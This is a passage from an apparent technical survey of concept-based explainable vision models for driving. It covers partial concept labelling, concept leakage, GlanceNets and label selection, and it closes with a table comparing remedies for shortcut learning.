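### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts that matter and let the model learn the others without labels. Sawada and Nakamura's CBM-AUC combined both kinds of concept on BDD-OIA and got good results. But it used all 21 of the dataset's concept labels, so those results don't show how few labels would be enough.

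Sinha and Zhang discuss this design as a remedy for concept leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose a "red light" unit outputs 0.9 for a red light at a junction and 0.7 for one on a plain road. A person would read both values as "red light", but the rest of the network can use the difference between them to detect the junction. The extra unlabelled units are meant to carry that information instead. Even the survey is unclear about whether this works, because one table lists their paper as fixing leakage and another lists the model as having no fix.

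Less leakage would make the "red light" unit more trustworthy, but the prediction could still depend on the junction just as much through an unlabelled unit, because labelling a concept makes it available to the network without ensuring that the network uses it. An engineer would have to limit the weights of the unlabelled units or test the whole model on new backgrounds.

GlanceNets, a 2022 model by Marconato and colleagues, combines partial labels with a variational autoencoder. According to Sinha and Zhang, it aligns the labelled concepts with some of the factors that the autoencoder finds, and discards pictures unlike those it trained on. Discarding pictures is sensible in a clinic, where a doctor can take over. In a car, the model might discard a picture of a red light on a plain road, but the car would still have to respond to the light.

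Another way to save effort is to label only some of the pictures, but which ones are labeled matters a great deal. In the earlier example, only the 20% of pictures that showed a red light without a junction, or a junction without a red light, could train a unit to distinguish the two. A random sample of 500 pictures would include about 100 of these exceptions, or only about ten if they made up 2% of the data.

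Unlabelled concepts could help engineers choose which pictures to label. Once an engineer suspects that a concept stands for junctions, the pictures most worth labelling are stops without a junction and junctions where the car may go, because there the concept disagrees with the action. Heidemann and colleagues' experiment with solid shapes suggests that this would help, since giving more weight to such exceptions helped the network recognise the weaker shape. Nobody seems to have tried it on traffic lights.

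### The remedies compared

The table leaves out the causal graphs, because they examine a network without changing it. Only C-SENN and CBM-AUC were tried on driving data.

| Remedy | Added information | Evidence | Remaining weakness | Driving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiSENN | Preference for independent factors | Aimed at clearer explanations, not at background bias | Redrawing favours large areas | No |
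| BotCL | Preference for consistent and distinct concepts | 74.0% on birds, against 64.2% for SENN | Accuracy tests kept the usual backgrounds | No |
| Prototypes shared between domains | Labelled pictures from a second domain | More consistent concepts and better adaptation on four datasets | Second domain must break the shortcut | No |
| C-SENN | Boxes from an object detector | Average action F1 of 0.618, against 0.539 for M-SENN | Masks keep irrelevant objects and remove the road | Yes |
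| CoBalT | Assumption that scenes consist of objects | Matches or beats rivals on standard benchmarks | Could rebalance the decisive object too | No |
| OCCAM | Outlines from a segmentation model | Up to 100% on benchmarks with misleading surroundings | Has to pick the right object | No |
| Removing bias concepts | Mistakes on pictures with class labels | Worst group on Waterbirds up from 45.9% to 63.8% | Harmed the digit networks | No |
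| *Discover and Cure* | Bank of named concepts with pictures | Singles out beds as spurious for cats | Misses shortcuts that are stable or not in the bank | No |
| S²COPE with filtering | Language model's descriptions, and labels for the patch collection | Patch-induced errors down from 74.9% to 59.9% | Filtering also changed the balance of classes | No |
| CBM-AUC | Human labels for 21 of 30 concepts | Average action F1 of 0.658, against 0.610 for a CBM | Prediction can still follow the unlabelled units | Yes |
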